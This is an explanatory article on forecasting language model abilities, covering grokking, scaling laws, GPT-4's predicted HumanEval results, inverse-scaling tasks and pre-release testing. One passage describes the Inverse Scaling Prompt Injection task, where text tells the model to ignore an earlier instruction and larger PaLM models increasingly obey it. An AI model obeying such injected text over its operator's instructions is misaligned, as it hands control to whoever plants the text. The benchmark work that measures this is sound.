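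Hidden progress does not necessarily give advance warning of a jump. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen, and they designed their measures by studying a model that had already made it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive such measures from a finished mechanism, then look for that mechanism in earlier checkpoints. Someone waiting for an unknown ability would not know what to look for.

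Grokking also depends on training conditions. In Nanda's experiments, the gap between training and test performance disappeared when there were enough training problems. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Large language models don't usually train on the same few examples thousands of times. The small models in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) are a closer parallel, because they went through their training data only once. At first they did poorly on both the problems they had seen and new ones. They gradually formed useful internal features, and then suddenly mastered the task.

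### How many jumps make a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for how models' overall loss could fall smoothly even if they acquire skills in jumps. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of many separate units, or quanta, such as a fact or a simple procedure. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

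Suppose the share of predictions that need the kth quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), for some positive constant α, and each quantum lowers the loss equally on the predictions that need it. After a model has learned n quanta, the loss it could still remove is roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

If α is 1, for example, the first ten quanta remove about 94% of the removable loss and the first hundred remove 99.4%. The tenth alone removes 0.6%, and the hundredth 0.006%. Each quantum produces a complete jump in the predictions that depend on it, but the later ones reduce the total loss too little to notice. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls as a power of model size, which is a scaling law.

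Michaud and colleagues built 500 artificial subtasks with these frequencies. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but ordinary text need not have the same structure. When the researchers followed individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single size, but more typically it improved at several. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many.

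The Pythia experiments of 2026 support part of the theory, since one of the skills Michaud's team had identified, continuing a numbered list, appeared abruptly. They also show that the order of learning is not fixed, because models trained from different seeds acquired the same skill at different times. *Physics of Skill Learning (2025)* reports another mismatch with the theory, which accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps.

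### From single skills to exams

A bar exam covers seven subjects in its multiple-choice part alone, and most questions need both legal knowledge and careful reading. Scores on it should therefore vary less between seeds than scores for copying a string. If an exam tested 100 unrelated skills equally, and a model had an independent 50% chance of learning each, the model's score would typically differ from the average by about five points. If the exam tested only one skill, every run would score either 0 or 100. Exam scores could therefore rise steadily even if models learned each skill suddenly.

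But real skills are not independent. A model that cannot answer in the required format may fail questions in every subject, as in the MMLU experiment. Learning from worked examples is another shared skill, and a model without it would do worse throughout an exam that uses few-shot prompting. Lacking one such skill could hold down the whole score, and acquiring it could make the score jump.

Scores can also rise more sharply when questions require several skills at once, just as they do in arithmetic when answers are longer and graded by exact match. Partial credit, which the bar exam gives for essays, makes the rise less sharp.

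The experiments with repeated seeds do not show how much luck contributed to GPT-4's exam results. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Larger models learned the simple tasks more reliably, so chance may matter less for those tasks in a model of GPT-4's size. To find out whether that also holds for exams, OpenAI would have to retrain GPT-4 with different seeds and give each version the same exam.

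## Predicting abilities in advance: HumanEval, Hindsight Neglect and Word in Context

A developer cannot repeatedly train a model of GPT-4's size to find the best settings. OpenAI gave this as its main reason for developing training methods that behave predictably at every scale, so that it could use small models to predict how a large one would perform. It used these methods to forecast GPT-4's loss and its results on part of HumanEval, a programming test. Both forecasts were largely accurate, but they concerned things that the small models could already do to some extent, and abilities that small models lack are much harder to forecast.

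### What OpenAI predicted

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss by fitting a scaling law to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of the compute, then extending the curve. It used no partial results from GPT-4. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training text. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

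In HumanEval, a model has to write functions in the programming language Python. The pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rates from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute, and registered the predictions before training ended. The formula was

−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k),

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and E is the average over a group of problems. The left side is 0 if the model always succeeds, and it grows as the pass rates fall.

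OpenAI did not publish α or k. Suppose the left side is 2 at 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and k is 0.2. Multiplying the compute by 1,000 multiplies the left side by 1,000^(−0.2), or about 0.25, reducing it to about 0.5. The typical pass rate therefore rises from e^(−2), or 14%, to e^(−0.5), or 61%.

| Share of GPT-4's compute | Left side | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.0 | 14% |
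| 1/100 | 1.3 | 28% |
| 1/10 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% |

The first two rows are enough to calculate the other three, because the left side falls by the same factor at each step. The pass rate does not rise by a constant amount or factor.

The "typical" pass rate here is a geometric average, which gives a lot of weight to hard problems. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric average is 30%. OpenAI's prediction therefore does not translate directly into GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

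A pass rate of zero would make the left side infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the calculation had solved at least once, given many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its report shows the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

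The result is impressive for a thousandfold increase in compute, but the method could not have made a forecast for a problem that none of the small models ever solved. OpenAI also noted that performance on a single problem may get worse with scale, so the method predicts average performance across a group of problems rather than the result on each one.

### Hindsight Neglect

Some scores fall as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such cases, and describe it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Some of these models were private, so contestants could not tailor their questions to those models.

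In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning tasks, the model reads about a bet and its outcome, then has to judge whether taking the bet was the right decision. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, the average result if someone took the same bet many times. The prompt includes solved examples. The bets below are invented.

| | The bet | Expected value | What happened | Right decision? |
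|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved example | 80% chance of losing $50, 20% chance of winning $10 | −$38 | lost $50 | no |
| Solved example | 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $40 | +$26.50 | won $40 | yes |
| Question | 90% chance of losing $100, 10% chance of winning $20 | −$88 | won $20 | no |

The player in the last row made a bad bet but got lucky. Both solved examples also fit a simpler rule, that a bet was right if the player won. A model that ignores the examples and guesses will get about half of such questions right, while one that has learned the simpler rule from the examples will get them all wrong. Better learning from examples can therefore lower the score, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that misleading examples caused the lower scores. In a sample of at least 50 questions, people's answers all agreed with the official ones.

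OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected the model to do worse than its predecessors. OpenAI gave no explanation, and outsiders cannot tell whether scale alone was responsible.

The scores of Google's PaLM models also fell at first and then rose with scale on several other prize-winning tasks. Scores on a task called Prompt Injection did the opposite, improving with scale up to a point and then getting worse. In that task, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore any instructions in the text that follows, and that text contains one.

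Not every downward trend reversed. In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. Small models usually copied a misspelt word correctly, while larger ones more often corrected it. McKenzie and colleagues published an example in which GPT-4 still corrected the spelling. The direction of a trend among small models was therefore an unreliable guide to how larger ones would perform, and nothing in the early scores showed which trends would reverse.

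### Word in Context

The mistake with Word in Context was to treat flat scores as evidence of a permanent limit. In this test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "They had a picnic on the bank of the river" and "She opened an account at the bank". Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Wei and colleagues report that no GPT-3 model did better than chance on Word in Context after seeing one solved example. With more examples, GPT-3 reached about 55% on practice questions, but this did not seem to come from scale and did not hold on the official test. GPT-3's developers suggested that the weak performance might come from the network's design or from its training objective, predicting the next token. The network reads from left to right, so it processes "bank" before it reaches "river" later in the sentence. They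 proposed training a model of similar size with a bidirectional design, in which each word can draw on the text on both sides.

The explanation was reasonable, and DeepMind's Chinchilla seemed to support it. Chinchilla, which also read from left to right and used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, scored no better than chance either. But Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then scored clearly above chance without the proposed change. The jump came between this model and the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which used roughly a ninth of the compute.

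PaLM's success on Word in Context shows that the task did not require a bidirectional design, though a bidirectional model might still have succeeded at a smaller size. A developer who had relied on the explanation about design would have wrongly concluded that bigger models of the same kind would never learn the task. This hardly matters for a harmless word test, but the same reasoning about a dangerous ability would give false reassurance.

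### Fine-tuning small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when an ability will appear if all existing models still perform at or near chance, a problem that OpenAI's method avoids. They used fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a particular task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at an earlier stage of pre-training than one that is only given a few examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning on more examples moves that point earlier still.

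Like Du and colleagues in their work on the loss threshold, they measured a model's progress by its pre-training loss L. They described the score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is the starting score, A is the slope of the rise and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then worked in three steps:

1. They took checkpoints from the training of a model with 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on different amounts of practice material.
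2. They estimated how the threshold E changes with the number of practice examples, D, using the curve E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C, where k, a and C are constants.
3. They extended this curve down to the handful of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 with 5,000 practice examples, 2.1 with 500 and 2.0 with 50. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.1, so five examples in a prompt should be enough once the loss reaches 1.9. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.05 can make this forecast even though the model still fails when given only a prompt.

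Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, and checked the forecasts against larger models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA and CoLA. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. Three of the small model's checkpoints had technically passed the GSM8K threshold already, but they scored less than 3%, so nobody would have noticed this without the larger models.

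They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method still worked.

| Benchmark | How much more compute the first successful model needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These forecasts span short distances. GPT-3's two largest models differed nearly fourteenfold in compute, so a forecast with this range would not have covered the gap between them. Snell and colleagues say that their results fall far short of OpenAI's thousandfold prediction, though OpenAI had the easier problem. The GSM8K figure is also the most favourable reading, because one forecast from a later checkpoint slightly missed the target.

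The researchers also forecast that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed on APPS, a difficult set of programming problems, at around 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range from 250 to 500 billion. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of the problems. Nobody has been able to check the forecast, because Meta's later 405-billion-parameter model, though within the range, belongs to the Llama 3 family and had different training data.

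It is also unclear why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change already under way inside the model, or bring out an ability the model already has. The method might also fail for tasks that combine many skills, such as working independently on a computer for hours, because the model may not learn all of them from a limited number of examples.

### Forecasts from public models

Most researchers cannot train a series of models themselves, but they can test models that others have released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The scores were so closely related that a single number per model, roughly its general ability, explained nearly 80% of the differences, and three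 numbers explained about 97%.

Within a family, these numbers rise in a nearly straight line as compute is multiplied. Families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so researchers can place them all on one scale. Ruan and colleagues then related a model's position S on that scale to its score on a new task:

log[score / (1 − score)] = β × S + c,

where β and c are constants. (With three numbers per model, each has its own β.) This gives an S-shaped curve. If each step along the scale adds 2 to the right side, a score might go from 2% to 12%, then to 50% and 88%. On a chart with few models, that would look like a sudden jump, although the formula behind it is completely regular.

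The researchers fitted such curves to the weaker models and checked them on the stronger ones. They included four tasks from Wei and colleagues' catalogue: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts from training compute alone. The researchers also used the results of models that did considerably worse than GPT-4 to predict its results on two tests of "agents", models that carry out tasks in many steps.

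Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on later models. By September they had 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and the forecasts for the four tasks held up, which is better evidence than most work in the field offers.

Unlike OpenAI's method, this one places a model on the scale using its scores on standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist. For an untrained model, a forecaster has to estimate its position from compute, using earlier models of the same family, and any error carries over into the forecast. The weaker models must also show some sign of the ability. Some in the study scored only slightly above chance, which was enough, but the formula can't predict performance on a task where all of them score zero.

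### How often scaling laws for tasks fail

The successes above come from tasks that researchers picked. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* covered a larger set and found only 18 of 46 tasks predictable, but that figure depends on what counts as predictable. The study required scores to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so it counted tasks with an S-shaped curve as unpredictable. Ruan and colleagues' method is designed for S-shaped curves and might have predicted some of those tasks. It would not help with tasks on which scores fell, fluctuated or showed no trend.

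The study also found that a trend can change when researchers alter details that seem unimportant, and this finding is harder to answer. In one comparison, researchers took two groups of models, each trained on a different collection of web text, and tested them on answering questions in conversation. The first group seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on web text, but the second did when they measured loss on program code. In another comparison, scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one team's data but went up and down in another's. The teams' models differed in design, and one team used fewer answer options per question.

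*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a more encouraging 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Models trained on the same text have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. A developer who keeps the text the same may therefore get reliable forecasts from loss. But developers often change the text between generations because better text is one of the main ways to improve a model.

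According to the study, its conclusion applies to current practice, and better techniques may overcome these problems. Until then, a developer who has found a good scaling law for one task and set-up has to check it again for each new task or set-up.

### Treating benchmarks like school exams

Examiners face a similar problem when candidates sit different papers. They need to separate how able a candidate is from how hard the questions were, and they use a set of statistical models called item response theory. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, applied it to language models. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

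p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z))),

where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and d describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If d is 1, a model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 2% chance on one of difficulty 4. If its ability rises to 2, the chances become 73% and 12%. Researchers can therefore estimate ability from easy questions and use it to predict the score on hard ones, provided that they know how hard those are.

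The researchers scored models by the probability they gave to the correct option, rather than marking answers right or wrong, and found that ability rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. After estimating each question's difficulty from existing models, they could measure a new model with 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark.

Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) describes this as cutting costs by as much as 99%, but the saving is in testing, and someone still has to train the small models.

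The main experiment was also more modest than the headline suggests. Its models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only whether the forecast could pick which of two training texts would produce the better model at that size. A method can do this well without predicting any score accurately. On three of the ten benchmarks, the new method did about as well as the best older one with far fewer questions, and on four it did better. On the other three it found no useful trend. Truong and colleagues say this is because nearly all the questions on those tests are about equally hard.

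In a smaller experiment, the researchers predicted how likely models were to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. They estimated the models' ability on the 2024 problems of the AIME mathematics competition, and these estimates predicted results on the 2025 problems well. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because it comes from only 12 models and 120 questions.

The method is limited for safety purposes mainly because it needs difficulty estimates from models that have already answered the questions. Truong and colleagues say this restricts it to established benchmarks. A test for a new dangerous ability has no such estimates, and if every model so far has failed all the questions, nobody can tell whether the next model is close to passing.

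Psychologists and computer scientists are also working on the related problem of predicting how a model that already exists will do on an unfamiliar task. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes making these predictions from a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Such a profile could help a company decide where to use the model.

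### Why developers test the models themselves

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how quickly AI is improving at the tasks involved in attacking or defending computer systems. In 2026, two models substantially exceeded its trend, so anyone who had prepared by extending that trend would have expected weaker models.

Underestimating a model's abilities does more harm than overestimating them, so a forecasting method that is right on average can still be too risky to rely on alone. If a forecast is too high, a developer takes some precautions earlier than necessary, but if it is too low, the developer may release a model that can break into computer systems with safeguards meant for one that cannot.

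Developers therefore test checkpoints during training and finished models before release for dangerous abilities. A direct test doesn't depend on a trend continuing, so it would have detected GPT-4's reversal on Hindsight Neglect and PaLM's success on Word in Context. It can also measure the effects of post-training, better prompts and tools, which a forecast based on pre-training leaves out.

Testing checkpoints matters because a finished model may already be a risk inside the company, where staff use it before release. If a test finds a dangerous ability halfway through training, the developer can stop or strengthen its security before continuing. The tests have to be frequent because, in small models, abilities have appeared between one checkpoint and the next.

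Forecasts remain useful for deciding when to test and what to prepare. Some safeguards take months to build, and Snell and colleagues note that governments also need time to plan. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that knowing a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about safety and release, and said it hoped registering predictions in advance would become a common goal.

Tests can also miss abilities, since a model may fail only because it wasn't given the right prompt. Fine-tuning helps reveal these abilities. If a checkpoint fails a dangerous task but succeeds after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, Snell and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained with only a few times more compute might succeed without fine-tuning.
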